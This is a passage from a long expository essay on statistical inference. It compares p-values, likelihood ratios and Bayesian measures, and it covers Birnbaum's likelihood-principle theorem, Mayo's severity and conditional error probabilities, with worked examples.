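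Mayo also judges the Bayesian standard by its error probabilities. In 1987 James Berger and Thomas Sellke gave a prior probability of one half to H0, the hypothesis that a normal mean has exactly a specified value, and spread the other half over a normal curve around that value. After a result with a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the probability of H0 is 37% with 10 observations, 60% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. Mayo applies this to inspectors who check that a plant's cooling water is at 150 degrees by averaging 100 samples, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the average is 152, the probability that the water is at 150 rises from 50% to 60%. But if the water is really at 151, the average will be below 152 about 84% of the time, so the inspectors will usually find evidence for the false hypothesis that it is at 150.

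The 5% test would miss an error of one degree just as often. She argues that someone who fails to reject H0 need not claim to have evidence for it, whereas under the Bayesian calculation the result is evidence for H0.

Much of the disagreement comes from putting half the prior probability on a single value. George Casella and Roger Berger, also in 1987, showed that the conflict can disappear in one-sided problems if the prior doesn't concentrate probability on one value. Kager and Meester give a likelihood ratio that corresponds exactly to the p-value in large samples. It compares a hypothesis that spreads θ evenly over a range just above the H0 value with one that spreads θ evenly over an equal range just below it. If the data lie above the H0 value with a one-sided p-value of p, the ratio is (1 − p)/p. A result 1.96 standard errors above the H0 value is therefore evidence of 39 to 1 that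 θ lies above that value rather than below it, but evidence of at most 6.8 to 1 against the value itself. Both ratios are right, and a p-value of 0.025 exaggerates the evidence only if someone takes it as evidence against the exact value.

Senn adds that Bayesians can disagree with one another just as sharply. He imagines two scientists who agree on the probability that a drug helps and on how much it helps if it does. The first thinks a drug that fails to help may do harm, and the second thinks it will do nothing. After a trial with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the first gives "no benefit" a probability of 5% and the second gives it 95%.

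These are good replies to anyone who uses a posterior probability to correct a p-value. They are weaker against the 6.8 ceiling, which needs no prior, and they don't make the p-value sufficient by itself. Mayo accepts that the same p-value indicates a smaller departure from H0 in a larger sample, and she expects readers to allow for this. The collisions are good evidence that the share exceeds 20%, but by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, whereas the patients' success rate was 33 points above 20%. A reader who sees only "p = 0.003" can't distinguish the two results. David Cox and David Hinkley gave formulas for requiring a smaller p-value as the sample grows. Kager and Meester conclude that, for a wide range of spread-out alternatives, the p-value multiplied by √n must be small for the ratio to be large.

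### Cox's two instruments

In 1958 David Cox described a researcher who tosses a fair coin to decide which of two instruments to use, one very precise and the other not. In the version given in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1,000. Suppose H0 is that the true value is 0 and H1 is that it is 1,000. The researcher ends up using the imprecise instrument, and it reads 1,400.

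The reading on that instrument is 1.4 standard deviations above 0, with a p-value of 0.081, so a 5% test would not reject H0. But the most powerful 5% test of the whole experiment, including the coin toss, rejects it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that this test uses the same likelihood-ratio cut-off for both instruments. The precise instrument can distinguish 0 from 1,000 almost without error, so it contributes almost nothing to the overall 5% error rate. The researcher can therefore allow a 10% error rate on the imprecise instrument, rejecting H0 on readings above 1,282, and still average 5%. This test has a power of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for one that allows 5% on each instrument. The p-value for the whole experiment is 0.040, half of 0.081, because the precise instrument would have been used half the time.

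Cox objected that the chance of having used another instrument "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" from the one actually used. The likelihood ratio is 2.5 whether or not the experimenter chose the instrument by tossing a coin.

The usual reply is to condition on the instrument and calculate error probabilities only over the readings that the instrument actually used could have given. Statisticians call this the weak conditionality principle. Mayo accepts it and would report 0.081. On her view, a sampling distribution is for interpreting the case at hand, so a test that does better on average can still be the wrong one to report. Lehmann and Romano are more cautious in their textbook and say that the choice depends on the context. A laboratory that repeats the whole procedure every day and cares only about its total number of errors would do better with the test that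 averages over the coin toss.

### What conditioning leaves unanswered

Conditioning removes the unused instrument from the calculation, but statisticians still have to decide which features of an experiment to condition on. The natural candidates are ancillary features, such as the coin toss, whose probabilities are the same whichever hypothesis is true. An experiment can have more than one ancillary feature, and conditioning on different ones can give different error probabilities.

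Evans (2013) gives an example with four possible results in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, which can be restated in terms of two genes. A third of people carry gene A and half carry gene B, whichever hypothesis is true. The hypotheses differ only in how often the genes occur together.

| Person carries | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/12 | 1/12 |
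| A only | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| B only | 4/12 | 5/12 |
| Neither | 4/12 | 3/12 |

A researcher tests one person, who has genes A and B, and chooses H0, the hypothesis that fits better. To say how reliable her rule is, she could calculate its error rates among carriers of A, which gives α = 1/2 and β = 1/4, or equally well among carriers of B, which gives α = 2/3 and β = 1/6. Among all people, α is 1/2 and β is 1/3. The likelihood ratio is 1/2 in every case. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, know of no restricted version of the principle that identifies the right feature in every problem.

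In other experiments, the feature a researcher wants to condition on is not ancillary. Peña and Berger repeat an example in which an instrument shows the true value θ, a number from 0 up to 1, with probability 1 − θ and otherwise shows 0. If θ is 0.4, the instrument is right 60% of the time. But any reading above 0 is certain to be right, so nobody who saw one would call it 60% reliable. The chance of a reading above 0 depends on θ, so the researcher cannot use the conditionality principle to justify conditioning on it.

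John Pratt's voltmeter story is the best-known example of this kind. In the version that Chugg and colleagues retell, an engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician uses a p-value to test whether their mean is 7. He then notices that her voltmeter only reads up to 10. None of the readings reached 10, but some could have, so he says the p-value has to be recalculated. The engineer replies that she would have switched to a meter with a higher range if any reading had reached 10, and he agrees that the original p-value is correct. The next day she calls to say that the second meter had been broken when she took the readings, and he tells her he will need to do a new analysis. She objects that she learned exactly what she would have learned if the second meter had been working.

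The correction can matter. If the voltages have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, about 7% of them would go off the scale. The likelihood ratio does not change, because each recorded voltage has the same probability density on either meter.

Conditioning on the instrument used doesn't solve this. The engineer used only the ordinary meter because every reading was below 10, and the probability of that depends on the mean she wanted to test. An error statistician can answer that a meter with a limited range is worse at detecting a high mean. That is a good reason to repair the second meter before the next experiment, but it is much less clear why a fault in the second meter should affect the strength of the evidence from readings that meter would never have taken.

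### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum used conditioning to argue against error probabilities altogether. He showed that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many error statisticians accepted.

A summary of the data, or statistic, is sufficient if, once it is known, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on θ. With 17 patients, the number of successes is sufficient. If there are 9 successes, for example, all 24,310 possible orders of successes and failures are equally probable whatever θ is. According to the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient statistic. According to the conditionality principle, when a coin toss chooses between two experiments, the result carries the same evidence as it would if the chosen experiment had been the only one planned.

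The two medical teams from earlier show how the proof works. The team that fixed its sample at 17 patients got a p-value of 0.0026, and the team that stopped at the eighth failure got 0.0015.

1. Imagine a mixed experiment in which a fair coin decides which of the two plans a team will follow.
2. By the conditionality principle, 9 successes and 8 failures in the mixed experiment, after the coin has picked the fixed plan, carry the same evidence as the first team's result. The same counts after the coin has picked the other plan carry the same evidence as the second team's result.
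3. In the mixed experiment these two results have probabilities ½ × 24,310 × θ⁹(1 − θ)⁸ and ½ × 11,440 × θ⁹(1 − θ)⁸. Take a summary that omits which plan the coin picked in these two cases and reports every other result in full. If the summary shows 9 successes and 8 failures, the probability that the coin picked the fixed plan is 24,310/(24,310 + 11,440) = 0.68, whatever θ is. The summary is therefore sufficient.
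4. By the sufficiency principle, the two results of the mixed experiment carry the same evidence.
5. The first team's evidence therefore equals the second team's.

The proof uses only the fact that the teams' likelihood functions are proportional, so its conclusion applies to any two results with proportional likelihood functions. This general conclusion is the likelihood principle. Anyone who accepts both premises cannot treat 0.0026 and 0.0015 as different strengths of evidence. The theorem is also a problem for Bayesians who choose priors by formal rules, because those rules can give different priors for different sampling plans.

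### Is the proof sound?

Early critics tried to block the proof by restricting its premises. James Durbin proposed in 1970 that a researcher may condition only on features that remain after she reduces the data to the smallest sufficient summary. The summary in step 3 omits the coin's choice, so she could not condition on it. John Kalbfleisch proposed in 1975 that she should condition only on features that were really part of the experiment, which excludes the coin because neither medical team tossed one. Defenders of the theorem could dismiss both restrictions as devised to avoid its conclusion.

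Mayo argued in 2014 that the proof fails even without such restrictions, because the meaning of an inference changes between steps. In step 4, which treats the two mixed results as equal, she takes the inference to be calculated from the whole mixed experiment, where both results have the average p-value of 0.0020. In step 2, which equates each mixed result with a team's own result, she takes it to be calculated from one plan alone, with a p-value of 0.0026 or 0.0015. A researcher who always reports the p-value for the plan followed obeys the conditionality principle. On Mayo's reading, the researcher also obeys the sufficiency principle, because any calculation from the whole mixture would treat the two results alike. But the researcher violates the likelihood principle, so the other two principles cannot entail it.

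Peña and Berger reply that Mayo has changed the sufficiency principle from Birnbaum's version, which applies to the conclusion a person finally draws, to one that applies to the output of a method used on the mixed experiment. Under Birnbaum's version, someone who reports 0.0026 for one of the mixed results and 0.0015 for the other violates sufficiency, because the sufficient summary is the same for both. In *Rejoinder*, Mayo (2014) insists that she uses Birnbaum's own definitions. She agrees with the statistician Philip Dawid that one can view "sufficiency and conditionality entail the likelihood principle" as a theorem, but she denies that anyone can use it to establish the likelihood principle without an unsound or circular argument.

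Peña and Berger seem to be right about the logic. Mayo's researcher does not accept sufficiency in Birnbaum's sense, because she applies it only within the plan actually followed. If someone asks why the result of the coin toss matters when a sufficient summary omits it, she can say that it determines the sampling distribution. Her position is consistent, but it assumes that a sampling distribution is part of the evidence, which her critics deny.

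Evans objects instead to the chain in step 5. A relation can hold between neighboring links in a chain but not between its ends. For example, 2 shares a factor with 6, and 6 shares a factor with 3, but 2 and 3 have no common factor except 1. Evans argues that Birnbaum proved only that chains of sufficiency and conditionality steps connect all results with proportional likelihoods. To get the likelihood principle, one must also accept every equivalence that such a chain produces, and Birnbaum did not state this as a premise. Someone might reject it because of cases like the two genes. Conditioning on A and conditioning on B are each one step from the full experiment, so a chain makes them equivalent even though their error rates differ. Evans adds that sufficiency is unnecessary, because conditioning on any ancillary feature already connects all the results that the likelihood principle treats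 as equivalent.

Peña and Berger answer that "carries the same evidence" is transitive, unlike "shares a factor". If each result has a definite evidential meaning, and the first result has the same meaning as the second and the second the same as the third, then the first has the same meaning as the third. They also point out that sufficiency is still needed if the conditionality principle covers only coin tosses between experiments, as it does in the proof above.

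In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) proved Birnbaum's theorem and counterparts of all ten of Evans's numbered results for experiments with finitely many results and parameter values. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Four conditioning steps are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. If "same evidence" means that a single function has the same value for both results, the likelihood principle follows. They leave open whether conditionality should be an equality of this kind.

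Conditioning need not be treated as an equivalence. In Cox's example, it replaces a p-value of 0.040 with one of 0.081 because 0.081 is the better assessment, not because the two are equal. Some statisticians have therefore proposed that conditioning refines the evidence instead of preserving it. Such a relation runs in only one direction, so nobody could use it to infer from the first team's result to the mixture and then from the mixture to the second team's result. Birnbaum came close to this view in 1975, when he blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation" of conditionality for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

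The philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof of the likelihood principle in 2015. According to Evans, who saw it before publication, it avoids some of the objections others had raised. But error statisticians can still reject the premises of any new proof. They have had a strong reason to look for a faulty premise since 1959, when Peter Armitage gave an example in which a researcher who samples for long enough is certain to reject a true H0.

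Examples of this kind persuaded Birnbaum. By 1968 he found the likelihood principle plausible only when the parameter has just two possible values, both named in advance. In other cases, he wrote, it allows interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability".

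## How can error probabilities be read as evidence?

Allan Birnbaum gave likelihoodists their best theorem, then spent much of the rest of his life looking for a way to use error probabilities as evidence. When he presented the theorem in December 1961, L. J. Savage called it "a landmark in statistics". But Giere (1977) reports in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence* that Birnbaum refused to move on to Bayesian statistics, which Savage saw as the obvious next step, and backed away from the likelihood principle almost at once.

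### Why Birnbaum gave up likelihood

In an unpublished 1964 manuscript, Birnbaum required that strong evidence against a hypothesis be improbable when that hypothesis is true. The law of likelihood violates this requirement when a researcher can pick the rival hypothesis after seeing the data, as in Royall's example of the trick decks. Birnbaum argued that his requirement conflicts with the conditionality principle, and so with the likelihood principle, unless the parameter has only two possible values.

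This left him without a theory he could accept. Bayesian theories were complete, but he knew of no adequate interpretation of prior probabilities in scientific research. Likelihood and error probabilities each seemed essential to any concept of evidence, but neither was enough alone, and he could not combine them.

Birnbaum published the argument in 1969. *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* (Mayo, 1992) quotes his conclusion that the likelihood concept gives no useful way to appraise or control "probabilities of erroneous interpretations". A year later he replied to an article in *Nature* that had named him among those who had analyzed the attractions of likelihood. His letter, *Statistical Methods in Scientific Inference* (Birnbaum, 1970), said that he was "not now" an exponent of likelihood. According to Giere, Birnbaum crossed out "now" in the copies he sent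 to people, apparently because it implied that he had once been one.

The likelihoodist Michael Lew, commenting on a blog post that reprints the letter, looked up the works Birnbaum cited and found only two arguments. One was that likelihood methods disagree with confidence intervals, which could equally count against the intervals. The other was the example of a measuring instrument with a single reading, which Lew thinks Birnbaum mishandled. Lew is right that a change of mind is not an argument. But Birnbaum's worry does not depend on the instrument example, because a researcher who refits the alternative after every observation is certain to reach two standard errors eventually.

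### "Decide to" and "decide that"

In his 1970 letter, Birnbaum said that statisticians had relied for decades on what he called the confidence concept, which uses Neyman and Pearson's control of error probabilities to interpret evidence. *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977), published after his death, states it as a condition that a concept of evidence must meet to be plausible. It must have a small probability, α, of finding strong evidence for H1 over H0 when H0 is true, and a much larger probability, 1 − β, of finding it when H1 is true.

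Neyman had described a test as a choice between actions. Birnbaum's example is a lamp manufacturer who tests 25 lamps from a batch and sells the batch if fewer than 3 are defective. Under this rule, the manufacturer holds back 8% of batches in which 4% of the lamps are defective and sells 54% of batches in which 10% are. The manufacturer decides *to* do something, whereas a geneticist who reports that two genes are linked decides *that* something is true, meaning that the data give the claim appreciable but limited support. The linkage might later help a couple decide whether to have another child, but Birnbaum regarded that as a separate problem. He also rejected the view that deciding that a claim is true is just deciding to act as if it were.

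A geneticist's "reject H0" is therefore incomplete without the error probabilities of her test. Birnbaum graded several such reports:

| Verdict | α | β | Birnbaum's interpretation | Likelihood ratio of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject H0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Worthless | 1 |
| Reject H0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Strong evidence for H1 | 15 |
| Reject H0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Very strong evidence for H1 | 80 |
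| Reject H0 | 0 | 0.2 | Conclusive evidence for H1 | No limit |
| Reject H1 | 0 | 0.2 | Weak evidence for H0 | 5, in favour of H0 |

The last column is an addition to his scheme. It shows the verdict's probability under the favoured hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, which is (1 − β)/α for a rejection of H0. His grades follow this ratio closely. A likelihoodist who knew only the verdict and the two error probabilities would rank these reports in the same order.

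Birnbaum used the distinction to answer an argument by Lindley and Savage for Bayesian theory. They assumed that someone who is indifferent between two tests would also accept a coin toss to choose between them. Suppose one test has α = 0.1 and β = 0, and the other has α = 0 and β = 0.1. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each error an average probability of 0.05, the same as a single test with α = β = 0.05. A manufacturer who only counts mistakes has no reason to prefer the coin toss or the single test. Birnbaum sometimes preferred the single test because both of its possible results are strong evidence (a likelihood ratio of 19), whereas each of the other tests can produce weak evidence.

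This is a good reason to separate evidence from action, but it brings back Birnbaum's earlier difficulty. Giere points out that refusing to average over the coin toss sounds like conditionality, which Birnbaum had argued conflicts with error control. Giere leaves open whether anyone could state the confidence concept precisely and consistently.

Birnbaum also admitted that the concept was "ad hoc". The best tests for a given problem might have error probabilities of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01), and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. One of his suggestions was to combine two of these tests. The researcher reports strong evidence for H1 if the (0.01, 0.05) test rejects H0, strong evidence for H0 if the (0.05, 0.01) test accepts it, and weak evidence otherwise. If H0 is true, the probability is 1% for a report of strong evidence for H1, 95% for strong evidence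 for H0, and 4% for weak evidence. The scheme resembles Royall's division into misleading, weak and correct evidence, except that Birnbaum set the boundaries by error rates.

### Pratt's question about tail areas

In *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, Pratt (1977) argued that Birnbaum's condition does not lead to error probabilities, because the likelihood ratio already satisfies it for two simple hypotheses. If "strong" means a ratio of at least k, strong evidence for H1 has probability at most 1/k when H1 is false, and is at least k times as probable when H1 is true as when it is false. Pratt therefore asked why anyone should report the probability of a tail of results when the probability of the observed result is just as objective. He accepted that the ratio can fail the condition when a hypothesis is composite.

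He also showed how little one may learn about the result from α and β. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 under H0 and 2.96 under H1. A reading of 1.555 has a tail probability of 0.06 under H0 and 0.08 under H1. Birnbaum called these values strong evidence, but the reading is almost halfway between the two means, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. For other pairs of simple hypotheses, the same two tail probabilities could occur with any ratio from 0.065 to 11.75.

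Birnbaum seems to have meant error probabilities fixed in advance, which makes his report even less specific. In the trial of 17 patients, the rule "reject H0 on 9 or more successes" has α = β = 0.0026. If we know only that the test rejected H0, the likelihood ratio is more than 380 in favour of H1. If we then learn that there were exactly 9 successes, the ratio falls to 4, and if there were 14, it rises to about four million. Birnbaum's report is the same in both cases. Pratt called a concept of evidence inadequate if it does not distinguish evidence of very different strengths.

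Mayo and Pratt found the same fault in Birnbaum's scheme. Pratt concluded that tests could never be more than rules of thumb, but Mayo concluded that researchers should calculate error probabilities for the result they actually obtained. She found a precedent for this in Egon Pearson's work.

### Egon Pearson's reading of his own theory

In 1974 Pearson sent Birnbaum notes on a draft of Birnbaum's paper. He wrote that in the 1920s and 1930s his outlook as a practising statistician had been evidential, but that the mathematics led to rules which, on the face of it, suggested a behavioural interpretation. He said people had since concentrated on that interpretation "to an absurd extent", and that he and Neyman should have stated the difference clearly.

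That was a recollection after four or five decades, but Pearson had already separated the two uses in 1947. He contrasted routine decisions, for which long-run error rates obviously matter, with an investigation that nobody will repeat. His example of the second was a comparison of two types of armour-piercing naval shell. Two of the 12 shells of one type failed to pierce the plate, as did five of the eight shells of the other type. Pearson calculated a probability of 0.052 for a difference at least this large if the types were equally good. He did not simply note which side of 5% the result fell on, and he wrote that no responsible statistician "would follow an automatic probability rule" in such a case.

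Pearson then asked why anyone should use the rule when there would be no repetition. He considered two answers. The first was that imagining repetitions gives "that clarity of view needed for sound judgment". The second was that a statistician who applies such rules to many different investigations will seldom be wrong overall. Mayo reads him as favouring the first answer. His treatment of the shells fits her reading, but he wrote that he "should not care to dogmatize".

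*Egon Pearson's Heresy* (Mayo, 2017) also discusses Pearson's claim that the "original heresy" in the Neyman-Pearson theory was his own, by which he meant the explicit use of alternative hypotheses. In the same 1955 reply to Fisher, Pearson disowned Neyman's phrase "inductive behaviour", calling it "Professor Neyman's field rather than mine".

Pearson (1962), in *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference*, came closest to answering the question Pratt asked fifteen years later. He and Neyman had considered basing inferences on the likelihood ratio. They found tail probabilities more meaningful because they wanted planning and interpretation to form "part of a single whole", and planning requires sums over the sample space. They were much less interested in cases where someone hands a statistician the data and asks for a conclusion. This explains their choice but does not show that others must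 make it. Royall also used error probabilities to plan studies, but he set them aside after collecting the data.

### Severity

Mayo and Spanos tried to supply the argument that Pearson had left out. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006), a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well if it were false. Severity is that probability. It depends on the claim, the test and the result, so 9 and 14 successes no longer get the same report.

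One example is a student who scores very high on a hard exam. On the behavioural view, a teacher may conclude that the student knows the material because teachers who draw such conclusions are rarely wrong. On the severity view, the teacher may conclude this because a student who had not mastered the material would hardly ever have scored so high.

In the trial of 17 patients, consider the claim that the success probability θ is above 0.3. A less favourable result would have been fewer than 9 successes. If the claim is false, θ is 0.3 or less, and the probability of fewer than 9 successes is lowest when θ is exactly 0.3. The severity is therefore

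P(fewer than 9 successes if θ = 0.3) = 0.96.

The same calculation gives the severity of any claim of the form "θ is above c":

| c | Severity of "θ is above c" | Likelihood ratio of θ = c to θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 89 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 4 |

The data are good evidence that the treatment works in more than 30% of patients, but Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* calls them "terrible evidence" that θ is as large as 0.7 or 0.8. The likelihood ratio of 31 for 0.7 over 0.2 does not contradict this, because it compares only those two exact values. The data fit 0.7 much better than 0.2, but they also fit lower values such as 0.5 much better than 0.2. For claims that θ is below some value, the less favourable results are those with more than 9 successes. The claim "θ is below 0.8" then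 has a severity of 0.99, so a severe tester would reject both success rates the researchers had in mind.

The severity of "θ is above c" is a familiar number, one minus the p-value for testing "θ is c or less". The claim has severity 0.95 when c is 0.31, which is the usual 95% lower confidence limit. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) credits severity with improving on confidence intervals by interpreting them as inferences and by grading many claims instead of one. A likelihoodist can accept these calculations and still deny that severity measures evidence.

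*Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) distinguishes two principles. The weaker one is that data are poor evidence for a claim if the method had little chance of finding it false. The stronger one is that passing a severe test is good evidence for a claim. Few people would reject the weaker principle, so most of the dispute is about the stronger one.

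### Does a frequency tell us about this case?

Suppose that θ can only be 0.2 or 0.8. Nine successes then give H1 a severity of 0.997, which is the probability of fewer than 9 successes under H0. Eight successes would have given H0 the same severity. Changing one patient's outcome therefore switches which hypothesis has the nearly perfect severity, although the likelihood ratio favors that hypothesis by only a factor of 4 in each case.

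In a comment on *Blogging Birnbaum*, Spanos recommends treating all possible values of θ as relevant, even when a researcher cares about only two. This removes the problem for a medical treatment, whose success rate could take any value, but not for the urns, where the likelihood ratio is clearly the better guide.

Spanos's own example shows a related difficulty. Of 9,869 newborns, 5,152 were boys. He compares two historical hypotheses, that the probability of a boy is 1/2 or 18/35 (about 0.514). The claim that the probability is above 18/35 has a severity of 0.938, which he takes as strong evidence for the second hypothesis. But that hypothesis puts the probability at exactly 18/35. Another commenter asked about the severity of a very narrow range starting at 18/35. That severity would be low, because values just outside the range would produce much the same data. The likelihood ratio compares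 the two hypotheses directly and favours 18/35 over 1/2 by about 4,500 to 1.

*Error and Inference* (2011) makes the more general objection that severity depends on the probability model that holds if the claim is false. For the claim "θ is above 0.3", the researcher can use the least favourable value, 0.3. But nobody can list all the ways a broad scientific theory could be false. In response, Mayo proposes testing small, local claims one at a time.

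A severity of 0.96 is also not a 96% probability that the claim is true. Suppose 19 new treatments in 20 have a success rate of 0.2 and the other has a rate of 0.5. Seven or more successes in 17 give the claim "above 0.2" a severity of at least 0.96, but 46% of the treatments that reach this standard would have a rate of only 0.2. Mayo and Spanos reply that severity measures "how well probed" a claim is, not how probable it is. Mayo also thinks people pay far too much attention to error rates across whole fields of research. The example of the student's exam partly supports her view, because we judge a score by what the exam can detect. But a sensible teacher would also want to know if almost nobody in the class had studied.

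### Which repetitions count?

Calculating an error probability requires choosing what to hold fixed in the imagined repetitions. Pearson's figure of 0.052 for the naval shells assumes that exactly 7 of the 20 shells fail in every repetition. If the number of failures can vary, the figure is 0.025. Pearson thought that either number raised considerable doubt about the shells being equally good, and that the two analyses answered different questions. His view is sensible given the modest difference, but it leaves the reader without a single measure of the evidence.

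Severity also depends on the stopping plan. If the medical team had planned to stop at the eighth failure, the severity of "θ is above 0.3" would be 0.974 instead of 0.960. Searching through subgroups for the best result has a much larger effect. If these patients were the most successful of 20 separate subgroups of 17, and θ were 0.3 in all of them, the probability that every subgroup had fewer than 9 successes would be 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44. The severity would therefore fall from 0.96 to 0.44, even though these 17 patients' results would be the same.

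Error statisticians welcome that drop, but it requires a reader to know about the other 19 subgroups. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo's severity refers to repetitions of the whole testing procedure, so an auditor must also check the parts the researchers did not report. Without that information, the 0.96 may be badly wrong, and a reader could not tell from the 17 results.

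### Large samples

Critics objected that the same p-value can mean very different things in small and large samples. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) and *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) answer by holding the p-value constant while the sample grows. In the version below, the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, H0 is that their mean μ is 0, and the sample mean is always 2 standard errors above 0, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.023.

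| Observations | Sample mean | Severity of "μ is above 0" | Severity of "μ is above 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.977 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.977 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.977 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.977 | 0.02 |

The last column keeps readers from mistaking a tiny effect for a large one. It also distinguishes the results for the patients from those for the particle collisions, which had nearly the same p-value. For the patients, the claim "above 30%" has a severity of 0.96. For the collisions, the claim "above 20.1%" has a severity of 0.88, while "above 20.3%" has a severity of less than 0.01.

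But the severity of "μ is above 0" is the same in every row, whereas a likelihood ratio that compares 0 with a wide spread of alternatives increasingly favours 0. Severity therefore addresses the complaint about the size of an effect but not the complaint about the exact value. The second complaint matters more to a physicist who thinks a new particle may not exist than to a doctor, who has no reason to think that a new treatment succeeds in exactly 20% of patients.

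*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) objects that the result depends on an arbitrary severity threshold, and that the researcher changes the hypotheses after seeing the data. The threshold is arbitrary. The trial supports "above 0.35" at a severity of 0.90, "above 0.31" at 0.95 and "above 0.24" at 0.99, and a researcher can report all three instead of choosing one.

The other objection has a better answer. Suppose a researcher always asserts the strongest claim of the form "θ is above c" that reaches 0.95. She is wrong only if c is at least as high as the true value of θ, and by confidence-interval theory the probability of that is at most 5%. She can therefore use the data to choose c and still keep the 5% limit, provided that she chose the parameter and the direction of the claim in advance.

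Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, notes that this error rate does not shrink as the sample grows. If μ is exactly 0.1, the false claim "μ is above 0.1" reaches a severity of 0.95 in 5% of studies, whether they have 25 observations or 25 million. He concludes that the threshold must rise with the sample size for such errors to disappear. But the problem is confined to claims that are only just false. If μ is 0.05, the same claim reaches 0.95 in 2.9% of studies with 25 observations, but in only about 0.013% of studies with 1,600.

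## Can one number serve as both likelihood ratio and error guarantee?

Birnbaum wanted reports of evidence that would rarely mislead, but his scheme gave 9 and 14 successes the same grade. The likelihood ratios for those two results differ by a factor of about a million, but converting a likelihood ratio into an error rate requires knowing more about the experiment. Statisticians have since looked for one number that both reflects such differences and limits errors. One candidate is the conditional error probability, an error rate calculated only among equally decisive results. Another is the e-value, a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if H0 is true, which limits how often it can be high.

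### Error rates among equally decisive results

In *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, Berger (2003) introduces conditioning with an example in which a researcher takes two readings, each equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below the true value. If the readings differ, the true value is halfway between them. If they agree, she has to guess whether both are too high or too low, and she is right half the time. Over many repetitions her method is right 75% of the time, but it would be silly to report 75% after seeing two different readings. She should report 100% when they differ and 50% when they agree.

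The statistician Jack Kiefer brought this idea into Neyman–Pearson theory in the 1970s. In *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, he wanted the stated reliability of a conclusion to reflect how clear-cut the result was but still be a frequency.

The rule "reject H0 on 9 or more successes" has an error rate of 0.0026 whether 9 patients recover or all 17. But 9 successes favour H1 exactly as strongly as 8 favour H0, so we can treat these two results as equally decisive and ask how often the rule is wrong when one of them occurs. If H0 is true, 8 successes have probability 0.0084 and 9 have probability 0.0021. Among trials with 8 or 9 successes, a true H0 therefore produces 9, and the rule wrongly rejects it, with probability

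0.0021 / (0.0084 + 0.0021) = 1/5.

The reported error is 0.2 instead of 0.0026. It falls quickly as the results become more decisive:

| Result is one of | Probability of the pair under H0 | Error rate within the pair | Likelihood ratio for the higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 0.010 | 1/5 | 4 |
| 7 or 10 | 0.027 | 1/65 | 64 |
| 6 or 11 | 0.068 | 1/1,025 | 1,024 |

The overall error rate has not changed. Multiplying each pair's error rate by its probability and adding up all the pairs gives 0.0026 again.

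Each error rate in the table is 1/(1 + R), where R is the likelihood ratio in the last column. This is because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from one half, so 17 − s successes are as probable under H0 as s successes are under H1. The error rate within a pair is therefore

P0(s) / (P0(s) + P1(s)) = 1/(1 + R).

By Bayes' theorem, this is also the posterior probability of H0 for someone who started at even odds. A frequentist and a Bayesian can therefore both report 0.2 for 9 successes, but they mean different things by it.

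Berger, Brown and Wolpert proved in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test* (1994) that grouping results suitably produces this agreement for simple hypotheses in general. In Berger's later version, the researcher calculates a p-value against each hypothesis for every result, and counts two results as equally decisive if their larger p-values are equal. For 9 successes, the p-values are 0.0026 against H0 and 0.011 against H1. For 8 successes they are reversed, so the two results count as equally decisive.

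In *Testing Simple Hypotheses*, Wolpert compares ways of reporting error for four normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1, where the mean is −1 under H0 and 1 under H1. The test rejects H0 when the average is above 0, and its error rate is 0.025. An average of 0.1 has a p-value of 0.014 but a conditional error of 0.31. An average of 1 has a conditional error of 0.0003. At exactly 0, the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the conditional error is 0.5, but the p-value is 0.023.

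### Is the conditional error really an error rate?

The conditional error keeps a frequentist guarantee. If H0 is true, the probability of rejecting it with a reported error of p or less is at most p, because within each group of results that lead to such a report, the test rejects H0 at most a fraction p of the time. The formula also doesn't involve the stopping plan, so the medical team that planned to stop at the eighth failure would report 0.2 as well.

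With whole-number results, the guarantee can require a random draw because the groups do not always match exactly. In the two-urn example, two white balls give a likelihood ratio of 4 and so a reported error of 0.2, but the half-white urn produces two white balls 25% of the time. To make 0.2 correct, the test would have to reject the half-white urn in only four fifths of the cases where both balls are white. Berger reports that a later construction requires very little randomisation.

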